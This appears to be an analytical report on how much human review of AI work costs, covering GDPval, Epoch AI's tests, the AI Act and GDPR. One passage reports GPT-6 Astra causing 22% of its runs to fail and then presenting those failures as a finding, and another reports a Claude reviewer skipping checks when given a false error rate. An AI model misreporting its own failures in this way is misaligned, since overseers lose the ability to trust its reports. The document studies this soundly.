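To estimate the saving, Patwardhan and colleagues assume that an expert asks the model once, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough:

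expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

M is the time the model takes, R is the review time, and H is the time the expert needs without AI. The win rate, w, is the share of AI deliverables that graders rated better than the human versions. The same formula works for cost.

The professionals estimated that a task took them an average of 404 minutes, worth $361 at the median wage for their occupations, and other experts checked these estimates. Monitoring software showed that graders took an average of 109 minutes, worth $86, to review a task. The reported ratios imply that GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and cost about 76 cents per task. It won 39% of the comparisons.

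Suppose a financial analyst has a task that matches these averages. If GPT-5's draft passes, the analyst finishes in 113.5 minutes and saves nearly five hours. If it fails, the analyst must then do the whole job, for a total of 517.5 minutes, almost two hours more than without AI. With a 39% chance of passing and a 61% chance of failing, the average is 360 minutes. The analyst therefore works only 1.12 times as fast with GPT-5 as without it, although GPT-5 is 90 times as fast as the analyst.

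| Improvement over an expert without AI | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 12.5% | 29.1% | 35.2% | 39.0% |
| Speed, no review | 327x | 186x | 161x | 90x |
| Speed, one attempt with review | 0.87x | 1.02x | 1.08x | 1.12x |
| Speed, repeated attempts with review | 0.46x | 1.06x | 1.28x | 1.39x |
| Cost, no review | 5,172x | 1,265x | 480x | 474x |
| Cost, one attempt with review | 0.90x | 1.06x | 1.13x | 1.18x |
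| Cost, repeated attempts with review | 0.53x | 1.22x | 1.47x | 1.63x |

Suppose an expert reviews one new draft after another until one passes. All four models are now obsolete, but their results still show when this kind of review saves time. With GDPval's times, more than about 28% of drafts must pass, because the model and the review together take 28% as long as the task. GPT-4o was below that level, so experts would have finished sooner by doing the work themselves.

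### How reliable the inputs are

The 109-minute figure may be too high. It comes from graders who had to learn the task and compare at least two versions of the work, while someone who commissioned a draft already knows what it is for. The formula also counts the time spent reviewing the AI's work but not the expert's, which a supervisor would often check too. Counting 109 minutes of review for every deliverable, whoever made it, would raise GPT-5's speed-up slightly, to 1.2.

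The definition of failure matters more. When other experts reviewed the drafts that had lost to the human version, they most often called them acceptable but weaker, and rated only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. An employer who redid only those would accept roughly 82% of GPT-5's drafts and get the work done 2.2 times as fast. Accepting the adequate drafts, instead of redoing every one that lost, could therefore almost double a firm's speed without a better model.

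The formula also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. GDPval's graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, although some of that disagreement was about style and layout.

Patwardhan and colleagues leave out the cost of catastrophic errors. Experts rated about 3% of the losing drafts catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Examples include a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. That is at most 1.8% of all drafts. At $86 a review, a firm would spend at least $4,700 reviewing drafts for each catastrophic one among them. This would be cheap for a hospital but might not be for a company making slides for internal meetings.

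### What better models don't shrink

Newer models pass far more often. Five 2026 models score between 78.6% and 86.0% on the public GDPval tasks, according to a leaderboard published by Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI. The same models score between 57.8% and 65.3% on Mercor's own extension of the benchmark, perhaps because the extension is harder or because developers have had a year to tune their models to the public tasks.

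The table below shows the formula's results for the top score from each version, using GDPval's original times. Mercor's score may count ties as successes, unlike the 2025 win rate, so the comparison with GPT-5 is approximate.

| | GPT-5 (39%) | Best on Mercor's version (65.3%) | Best on public tasks (86.0%) | A model that never fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's time | 4.5 min | 4.5 min | 4.5 min | 4.5 min |
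| Review | 109 min | 109 min | 109 min | 109 min |
| Redoing failed work | 246 min | 140 min | 57 min | 0 |
| Total | 360 min | 254 min | 170 min | 114 min |
| Speed-up | 1.12x | 1.59x | 2.38x | 3.56x |
| Cost | $307 | $212 | $137 | $87 |

As the success rate rises from 39% to 86%, the time spent redoing work falls by more than three-quarters. Review takes as long as before, so its share of the total time grows from 30% to 64%.

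Review also costs more per failure prevented as models improve. With the 86% model, a firm that reviews everything and redoes what fails pays $137 a task, while a rival that does neither pays less than a dollar and delivers bad work about one time in seven. The first firm therefore pays about $975 for each failure it prevents, up from about $500 with GPT-5. With a model that failed once in a hundred tasks, it would pay nearly $9,000. Better models lower the firm's total bill, but they also weaken the case for review unless the rare failures are very costly.

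### Counting the errors along with the minutes

Reviewers could spend less time checking work from a model they trust. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo argues that such savings are easy to misread and gives the example of two analysts who use the same AI draft for a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst saves more time, but that brief still contains both errors.

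Lijo therefore recommends auditing the finished work, both with and without AI, and reporting the price at which the time saved stops being worth the additional errors:

break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task / additional errors per task

In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. With GPT-4 and some training in prompting, they took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. Using GPT-4 saved 11.5 minutes per problem but raised the error rate by 24.5 percentage points, so it saved time overall only if a client needed less than about 47 minutes to discover and undo a wrong answer. In another trial, doctors using GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case and reasoned somewhat better.

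The choice of average also affects the result. Lijo reanalyzed an early-2025 experiment by the research group METR, in which experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. AI made them 19% slower if every task counts equally in percentage terms, but 24% slower in total hours. A firm pays for hours, so it should use the second kind of figure to estimate what a check costs. (The result itself is out of date. In METR's follow-up later that year, the returning programmers were faster with AI by either method.)

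Lijo also ran an experiment on checking, with AI reviewers instead of people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs that each contained nine financial figures, and Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer could look up each figure in the companies' filings. Under its instructions, a lookup counted as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs had an error.

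When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer nearly always checked either every figure or none. At an error rate of 2%, three in four reviews involved no lookups. At 5%, about half covered every figure, and at 10% and above, all of them did.

In another part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts contained an error, but Lijo told the reviewer that only 3% did. The reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true error rate. Using the experiment's stated time values, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused damage equivalent to 135 minutes. An instruction to treat the 3% rate as unverified made little difference. In many reviews, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

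The minutes in this experiment are numbers written into a prompt, and people may not behave like Claude. But the result suggests that an overstated accuracy figure could weaken a check without anyone intending it. A firm that took the error rate from a vendor's brochure would run the same risk.

In the same experiment, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. Having Sonnet review Haiku's drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet do the work alone, and the review corrected nothing. From these drafts, Lijo could conclude with 95% confidence that Haiku's error rate was below 2.1%, low enough to skip review at the stated prices.

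### When every draft needs correction

GDPval's tasks come with complete instructions, which real assignments often lack. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, under conditions closer to those of an ordinary job. The first round, in October 2026, covered 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

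The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its employees. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of their work if a person had submitted it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, including newer versions of both leaders. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Again, no model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analyzing a data center. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better work by people, which suggests that firms would have trouble replacing the human reviewer with another copy of the model.

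Some of the mistakes would take a reviewer a long time to find. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of its runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, and anyone who read only the write-up could have believed it.

A score of 82% is not a success rate of 82%. By Epoch AI's standard the success rate was zero, and under GDPval's formula, a model that always fails makes the expert slower, at 0.78 times the normal speed. That is too pessimistic if the expert can repair a draft instead of starting again. Suppose every draft needs repair, and the repair takes a fraction f of the time needed to do the task by hand:

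expected time = M + R + fH

With GDPval's times, AI saves time if repairs take less than about 72% as long as the original task. The work goes 1.3 times as fast if repairs take half as long as the original task, and 1.9 times as fast if they take a quarter as long.

Hong and colleagues warn against inferring f from the score. A draft that meets 82% of the requirements may need more than 18% of the work, because models may satisfy the easy requirements and leave the hard ones. Sometimes f is close to 1. In an earlier test, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5 two rounds of comments on an article and still preferred to rewrite it from scratch, so the time spent on the comments saved no work.

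AI models also have low success rates on other tests of long, messy assignments. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 matched or beat a paid professional on 15.8% of freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and animation. The best model scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out. If reviewing a freelance project takes the same share of the working time as in GDPval, and a person has to redo failed projects, a success rate of 15.8% is still too low to save time. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found that the best model met every criterion on only 3% of the company's long office tasks.

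Review can become unnecessary for one task while remaining essential for another. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple charting task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that task in its daily work.

### One radiologist instead of two

A randomized trial in Sweden tested the effect of reducing human checks in breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. The trial assigned about 106,000 women either to that standard or to a system in which AI first scored the images for risk. Most mammograms in the AI group were then read by one radiologist, and those with the highest scores by two. These radiologists could also see what the AI had marked as suspicious.

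The news site ecancer reports that interim results showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload. If the standard is two readings per woman, that leaves about 1.1 readings each. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI |
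|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| False alarms | | No more than with two radiologists |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | | 12% fewer, not statistically significant |

Together, these figures imply that screening with AI found about 29% more cancers. The detection rate therefore improved mostly because screening found more cancers, and much less because fewer appeared later. Some of the additional cancers might never have harmed the patient, and researchers would need to follow the patients for longer to find out.

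In the trial, AI assisted the radiologists and a second radiologist read only the riskiest images, so the results don't show the effect of dropping the second reader alone. A third group, with AI and two radiologists for every mammogram, would have separated the effect of the AI's help from the effect of fewer second readings. The trial also didn't test removing people altogether, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The trial measured workload as the number of readings, so the saving in hours could be smaller if the remaining readings take longer.

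Even so, this is stronger evidence than any of the office benchmarks, because it compares two complete systems on real patients and follows them long enough to count missed cancers. A clinic that kept two radiologists and no AI would pay for about 79% more readings and, on these results, find fewer cancers. Unlike the expert reviews at Epoch AI, the clinic's second reading would add cost with no visible benefit.

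### Customer service, invoices and claims

Many firms now use AI agents to answer customers, process invoices and settle insurance claims. There seem to be no independent measurements of how long people take to approve these agents' actions, or how often the agents pass a case to a person. The published figures are mostly vendors' claims about the share of cases their agents resolve alone.

Those claims are a poor basis for estimating the cost of review. A firm may count a case as resolved when the customer gave up on the chatbot. It may also have given the chatbot only its easiest cases, and the share of cases resolved doesn't show how long the other customers waited for a person.

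The closest independent evidence comes from a study of customer support by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which AI suggested replies and an employee decided what to send. According to Lijo's summary, less-skilled employees resolved 30% more problems per hour. The most skilled gained little or no speed, and the quality of their work declined slightly. A person approved every message, so output can evidently rise a lot even with a human decision point. But the study compared employees with and without AI, whereas a firm worried about its rivals would need to compare employees using AI with AI that answers customers on its own.

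A firm can get the missing numbers from its own records. If an agent processes 1,000 invoices a day and refers 5% of them to a clerk who spends six minutes on each, the reviews take five hours. At the underwriters' wage of $45 an hour, that costs $225, or about 23 cents per invoice processed. If the clerk's department instead had to approve all 1,000 at one minute each, the work would take almost 17 hours and cost 75 cents per invoice. The firm should also record the time between referral and decision, because a delay that doesn't matter for an invoice due in 30 days can lose a customer who is waiting in a chat window.

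## Cost estimates for legally required human review

Some firms are legally required to keep a person involved. Officials often estimate the cost of such a law before it takes effect, but what they count depends on what the person must do. If an underwriter must spend 20 minutes reviewing every application, a lender that receives 60 a day, or about 15,000 a year, needs 5,000 hours of review a year. If the law only lets applicants request a human review, and 5% of them do, review takes 250 hours.

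### The EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, which include software that scores people's creditworthiness or decides which students a university admits. Under Article 14, the provider of such a system, usually its developer, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

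Article 26 requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). The deployer can otherwise organize its staff as it chooses.

Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a lender might comply by having an employee monitor the scoring software and step in when something looks wrong. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera to a watch list. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although police and border authorities can be exempt. If each person took three minutes, at €32 an hour, checking a match would cost €3.20.

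Published guides disagree about when these duties begin, partly because the dates changed in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) contains the amended dates.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

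The amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 14 and 26, so in December 2026 the Act doesn't yet require anyone to provide human oversight of a high-risk system. The dates still cause confusion because the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026 (Eduverse, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). National authorities also gained their enforcement powers that day (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026).

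A high-risk system already in use on the starting date has to comply with the Act's oversight duties only if its design later changes significantly, or by 2 August 2030 if public authorities use it. A private lender that installs a credit model in November 2027 and never redesigns it could therefore avoid those duties, while a competitor that installs a new one two months later would have to meet them.

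### Automated decisions about individuals

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) describes it as "a prohibition with limited exceptions". A firm may automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, state their case and contest the decision.

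A lender can therefore have an underwriter make each decision, or let software decide under one of Article 22's exceptions and offer a human review on request. Article 22 may still apply if the underwriter signs whatever the software recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22, but EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change. The Council agreed its negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament were still to come, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so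 the existing Article 22 remains in force.

The UK loosened its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Firms can now let software make most significant decisions alone if they inform the people affected and let them contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The change mainly frees UK lenders from having to fit automated decisions into one of the old exceptions. Lenders still have to pay someone to handle requests for review.

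In California, firms must comply with new rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*. The California Privacy Protection Agency explained in its response to public comments that the rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They apply to significant decisions, such as whether someone gets a job or an apartment.

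A California firm can satisfy the rules in several ways, with very different labor costs:

- It can have a person make each decision. Decisions with "human involvement" fall outside the definition, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. The reviewer has to know how to interpret the software's output and have the authority to change the decision.
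- It can automate the decision and let consumers appeal to a human reviewer. In that case it generally doesn't have to let them opt out of automation, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope* explains.
- It can offer an opt-out instead, and then needs some other way to decide the cases of people who use it.

A landlord who chose blocking review would have to read every rental application before answering. With appeals, the landlord could answer everyone immediately and read only the disputed cases, but an applicant whom the software wrongly rejected might lose the apartment before anyone heard the appeal.

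### Where the €7,764 comes from

The most detailed official estimate of the cost of human oversight dates from before the AI Act became law. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated the cost of five proposed requirements and put human oversight at €7,764 a year for a system worth €170,000. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone did the study for the European Commission.

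| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring staff | 10 hours | €320 |
| Upgrading software | 9 hours | €288 |
| Training staff | 8 hours | €256 |
| Buying extra software | One purchase | €500 |
| Employing a data scientist | A tenth of a full-time job | €6,400 |
| Total | | €7,764 |

The hourly wage is €32, the EU average for the information and communication sector. The other four requirements cost €2,763 for training data, €4,390 for record-keeping, €3,627 for providing information and €10,733 for accuracy and robustness. All five requirements together cost €29,277, or 17.2% of the system's value. Human oversight makes up a little over a quarter of that total.

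Renda and colleagues also estimated that an independent inspection of a new system would cost €23,000. They give the cost of inspecting human oversight as €1,600, which appears to be a mistake. Their table lists six hours at €400 an hour, which is €2,400, and the study's total is correct only with that figure. Preparing the paperwork on oversight would add €960.

The €7,764 is an assumption about staffing, and Renda and colleagues acknowledged that they had little evidence for it. They didn't know how many existing systems lacked adequate oversight, what kind of oversight regulators would accept, or whether firms would have to redesign their systems. Their study lists four forms of oversight: approving each output before it takes effect, reviewing it afterward, monitoring the system live, and building limits into its design. These have very different costs, but the estimate uses one figure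 for all four.

The €6,400 figure best fits monitoring. At €32 an hour, it pays for 200 hours a year, or about 48 minutes per working day. The table applies the same wage to the lender with 15,000 applications a year and leaves out set-up costs and idle time.

| Arrangement | Hours a year | Labor cost a year | Cost per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| An underwriter reads every application | 5,000 | €160,000 | €10.67 |
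| An underwriter reads the 5% that applicants dispute | 250 | €8,000 | 53 cents |
| The study's data scientist monitors the system | 200 | €6,400 | 43 cents |

If the data scientist spent all 200 hours reading files, they could read 600, or 4% of the total. So a lender can't use the study's estimate to work out the cost of keeping an underwriter's signature on every loan. Those signatures would cost nearly as much each year as the whole €170,000 system.

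The 5% in the table is invented, and a firm's actual rate could be much lower or higher. Few users appealed when YouTube removed their videos, but someone who is refused a mortgage has more reason to appeal.

### Wages, system size and time

Most of the experts whom Renda and colleagues consulted thought a wage of €32 was too low for AI specialists. The team replied that these experts worked in richer economies and that an EU average was more suitable. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, also objected to the wage in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, arguing that AI developers and compliance staff earn far more. Doubling all the labor costs would raise the oversight estimate to €15,028, but this affects the cost less than whether a person monitors the system or reads every file.

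Renda and colleagues also assumed the size of the system, based on online price guides that list custom AI systems at $100,000 to $300,000. They counted a system costing twice their assumed amount as two units, with twice the oversight. They say the exact value is secondary, because they asked experts to judge compliance costs relative to development costs.

Basing the estimate on a system's cost is reasonable for documentation, since a complicated system takes longer to describe. It works badly for human review, where the work depends on the number of decisions. The estimate for a €17,000 credit model would be only 20 hours of oversight a year, whether it decided ten applications a day or 10,000.

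The estimate also includes the whole €7,764 as an annual cost, although a firm wouldn't normally hire the same person or buy the same software every year. The cost in a later year would be about €6,656, for only the data scientist and perhaps the training.

By contrast, the EU-wide totals are too low where firms buy systems that last, though less so where they pay for AI by annual subscription. Renda and colleagues estimated the number of systems by dividing each year's AI spending by €170,000, then counted one year of oversight costs for each. If a lender buys a system outright and uses it for five years, the totals include only the first year of oversight. Five years would cost about €34,400, or 20% of the purchase price, compared with 4.6% for a single year.

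### How €31 billion became €1 billion

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, used the study to argue that the AI Act would be extremely expensive. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* gives that five-year total and an annual cost of €10.9 billion by 2025. CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the Center had misread the figures.

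The main problem with the €31 billion figure is that it applies the 17% to all AI spending. The Act's main requirements cover only high-risk systems, which the study assumed were 10% of the total. CEPS also pointed out that a firm pays the full 17% only if it wasn't already doing any of the required work.

The study's tables reproduce both sides' figures. Each row below gives the total for 2021 to 2025, and the last column shows human oversight's 26.5% share of it.

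| Assumptions | Cost to the EU | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| All AI systems, no existing compliance, fast market growth | €31.3 billion | €8.3 billion |
| The same, but only 35% of systems | €11.0 billion | €2.9 billion |
| The same, but only 10% of systems | €3.1 billion | €830 million |
| 10% of systems, with credit for existing compliance | €2.4 billion | €640 million |
| The same, with slow market growth | €1.0 billion | €270 million |

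Most of the gap comes from the share of systems that count as high-risk, which alone changes the total by a factor of ten. The choice of market forecast changes the total by a factor of 2.3, and the credit for existing compliance changes it by a factor of 1.3.

CEPS is right about the main point. The €31 billion is calculated correctly for a law that covers every AI system, which was one of the options the study priced, but the Commission proposed a narrower law. The figure also conflicts with the Center's own description of the Act, in which a little over a third of the economy outside finance counts as high-risk. Applying the 17% rate to only 35% of AI spending gives about €11 billion.

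Even a third is probably too high. CEPS notes that the Act covers only particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, it covers software that assesses students or decides who gets in, but not timetabling software.

Nobody measured the 10% share. The Commission expected it to be between 5% and 15%. That range would put the fast-growth estimate, with credit for existing compliance, between €1.2 billion and €3.6 billion. Renda and colleagues said the true share was unknown and expected firms to respond to the law, perhaps by avoiding high-risk uses. Partly for this reason, Voss asked the Parliament to commission a new assessment.

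The credit for existing compliance is a weak measure of existing human oversight. Renda and colleagues based it on how heavily each sector uses data. They assumed that IT firms, the heaviest users, could avoid half of the compliance cost. On the same scale, health care could avoid only 7% in 2020, although doctors routinely check test results before acting on them. A hospital may therefore need to spend much less on extra oversight than its sector's estimate implies.

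The Center also warned that a small or medium-sized business with one high-risk product could face costs of up to €400,000. CEPS replied that this figure probably combined the cost of setting up a quality management system, up to €330,000, with the €71,400 a year needed to maintain it. A firm that already has such a system avoids much of this cost. Almost none of the €400,000 pays for human review, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a human decision point.

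### Estimates after the fact

Nobody can yet compare the €7,764 estimate with what firms spend to meet the duty. Renda and colleagues assumed the law would take effect in 2022, but the high-risk requirements applied in none of the five years in the dispute. Firms that prepared early may have spent money on oversight, though they could also have had other reasons.

The preamble to the July 2026 amendment describes the compliance burden so far as "heavier than expected" but gives no amount. It attributes the extra burden to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, so the remark isn't evidence that human oversight itself costs more than Renda and colleagues thought.

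Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018, long enough to measure its effects, but no published estimate seems to separate the cost of its human reviews from the rest of GDPR compliance. Voss says that when the Commission assessed the GDPR, it calculated what firms would save from uniform data protection rules across countries but never what they would spend to comply.

A lender could produce the missing figure from its own records by counting the requests for human review, the minutes spent on each and the decisions that changed. In California, firms that offer appeals could start counting in January 2027.

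### Why delay and lost business are missing

Renda and colleagues used a version of the Standard Cost Model, a common method for estimating what rules cost. An analyst lists the tasks a rule creates, such as holding a meeting or correcting an error, and looks up a standard number of minutes for each. The analyst multiplies the minutes by a wage and by how often the task occurs to get the labor cost, then adds the cost of purchases and extra staff.

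This calculation excludes waiting time, because nobody works on a file while it sits in a queue. The underwriter's 20 minutes count the same whether the applicant hears back in an hour or a week. An analyst would need data on each firm's queue to include the wait.

Some respondents to the Commission's consultation warned that human oversight could be especially harmful where a very fast response matters, such as in accident avoidance and high-frequency trading. Others said human intervention could make a system's output less accurate. Renda and colleagues report these objections, but the €7,764 estimate includes nothing for delay or lost accuracy.

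Lost business is harder still to include, because it depends on what customers and competitors do. Suppose the lender loses one loan a day because of its new review step, and a typical loan earns €500. Over 250 working days it would lose €125,000, or 16 times the study's estimate for human oversight. Under the same law, it would lose nothing if applicants didn't mind waiting.

An official estimate may also have good reason to leave this loss out. If the applicant borrows from another EU lender instead, that lender gains most of what the first one loses, so the cost to the EU economy is small even though the first lender is still €500 poorer. A government estimating what a law costs the country therefore needs a different figure from a firm estimating what a check costs it relative to its rivals.

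The Center for Data Innovation, which does not support the law, also left opportunity costs, such as slower productivity growth, out of its €31 billion estimate. Voss wanted an assessment to include small firms that decide not to invest in AI. He also asked about outside legal advice, which Renda and colleagues list as a possible expense but do not estimate.

A regulator could estimate the full cost more closely by asking a sample of firms when each case entered and left human review, and how many customers withdrew in between. If firms started review on different dates, the regulator could compare customers who had to wait with similar customers who didn't. The AI Act's exemption for older systems may make this comparison possible after December 2027, because lenders with old and new credit models will compete for the same borrowers under different rules.

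## Calculating the competitive penalty

The EU study's €7,764 covers a reviewer's hours and some software. To calculate a competitive penalty from costs like these, a firm also needs to know how its customers and rivals respond. Their response depends on whether the firm competes on price or speed, and on whether review limits how much it can sell. The four formulas, one for each case, give the cost of review before subtracting the losses it prevents.

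### When firms compete on price

A firm that reviews only some items still has to spread the bill over everything it sells:

added cost = share of items reviewed × cost per review / price

Suppose a company uses AI to translate business documents for $20 each, and an editor reviews 10% of them at $2 per review. The reviews add an average of 20 cents to the cost of each document, or 1% of its price.

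The effect on sales depends on two more numbers. Pass-through is the share of the added cost that the firm puts into its price. Demand elasticity is the percentage change in a firm's sales when it raises its price by 1%. Ignoring the minus sign,

lost sales = added cost × pass-through × elasticity

If the company passes on the full 20 cents and its elasticity is minus 4, it loses about 4% of its sales. If it had 10% of the market and its rivals picked up those customers, its share would fall to 9.6%.

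The company could instead keep its price at $20 and absorb the cost. If a document costs $15 to produce, the profit on each one drops from $5.00 to $4.80, which is also 4%. The two results match because a firm at its most profitable price has a profit margin of one divided by its elasticity, here 25%. At that price, a small increase gains about as much in margin as it loses in sales. So for a firm that already charges roughly the right price,

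lost profit = added cost / profit margin

whatever its pass-through. Pass-through mainly determines whether the firm loses customers or margin.

Firms usually do some of each. *International Shocks, Variable Markups, and Domestic Prices* (Amiti, Itskhoki and Konings, 2019) found that a typical Belgian manufacturer raises its price by 0.6% when its own costs rise by 1%, and by 0.4% when its competitors' prices rise by 1%. The translation company's 20 cents is 1.33% of its $15 cost, so if it responded like a typical firm, it would raise its price by 0.8%, or 16 cents, and its sales would fall by 3.2%. An earlier version of the paper, *International Shocks and Domestic Prices*, reports that small firms pass on their whole cost increase and large ones only about half.

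Using data from US shops, Burya and Mishra (2022) found that demand becomes less elastic as a firm's market share grows, so a small firm's customers tend to be quicker to leave when it raises its prices. A small firm that keeps a human check that its rivals have dropped would therefore probably lose a larger share of its sales than a market leader with the same added cost.

*Pass-Through of Own and Rival Cost Shocks*, a study of US oil refineries, found that pass-through ranged from almost none to full, depending on whether the cost change affected one firm, a region or the whole industry. If only one firm pays for human review, it can't rely on a pass-through figure from an industry-wide cost change, because its rivals have no reason to raise their prices.

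Price elasticity is harder to estimate. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated it for companies that host open AI models and sell access through OpenRouter, an online marketplace. Adjusting for the date and a few service features, such as speed, they found an elasticity of minus 0.55. When they compared companies hosting the same model, it was minus 1.08, and their preferred estimate is minus 1.11. Better models cost more and attract more users, which hides much of the effect of price unless the comparison holds the model constant.

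*State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter traffic, shows how wrong an estimate can be without that step. Across all models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. A firm that took this as its own elasticity would conclude that it could raise prices and lose almost no use.

Even minus 1.11 probably understates how strongly customers respond to price over several years. It would justify a 90% profit margin, which seems implausible for companies that all sell access to the same free models. The estimate covers day-to-day reactions, but customers may need months to switch. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for many requests, partly by price, so some of the measured response isn't the customers' decision.

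### When customers dislike waiting

If a review delays an order, the firm can estimate the loss from customers' sensitivity to delay:

lost sales = share of items reviewed × added delay × share of sales lost per unit of delay

The last number takes care to measure. Shops have their longest queues when they sell the most, so a simple comparison could suggest that longer waits increase sales. A credible estimate needs a delay that changed for a reason unrelated to demand.

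A US clothing retailer opened a warehouse that let it deliver faster to western states, and it did not announce the change. Delivery there had taken seven days, and online sales rose by 1.45% for each business day saved, according to the abstract of a 2019 study by Fisher, Gallino and Xu in Wharton's *Marshall L. Fisher*. The effect built up gradually as customers ordered more often, so a trial lasting a few weeks would have understated it.

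If a clerk at a similar retailer checks 10% of orders for fraud, and each check delays the order by one business day, the formula gives a loss of 0.145% of sales. Checking every order would raise the loss to 1.45%.

Another retailer changed only the delivery time it promised. Emory Business's *Optimizing the delivery speed promise can boost sales* (2020) reports that promising delivery a day sooner raised sales by 0.73% and profits by 2.0%, and that promising slower delivery did similar harm. The result for slower promises is useful here because human review slows a firm down, while most of these studies measure the benefit of speeding up. A firm also can't assume its profit will fall by the same percentage as its sales, since the two rose by different percentages in this study.

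People react to much shorter delays when they are in front of a screen. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. Some answers were slowed by congestion at the companies running the models, which was unrelated to the question. Each doubling of the wait made a visitor 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question, from a base of roughly 22%. The delay had no detectable effect on which answer visitors preferred, so a firm that only asked customers to rate its answers could miss the drop in follow-up questions.

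A follow-up question isn't a sale, but estimates from the OpenRouter marketplace show a similar pattern. Demirer and colleagues found that a 10% longer wait for the first word of a host's answer was associated with about 1.3% less use of that host. This is weaker evidence that delay reduces use, because heavy use can itself slow a host down.

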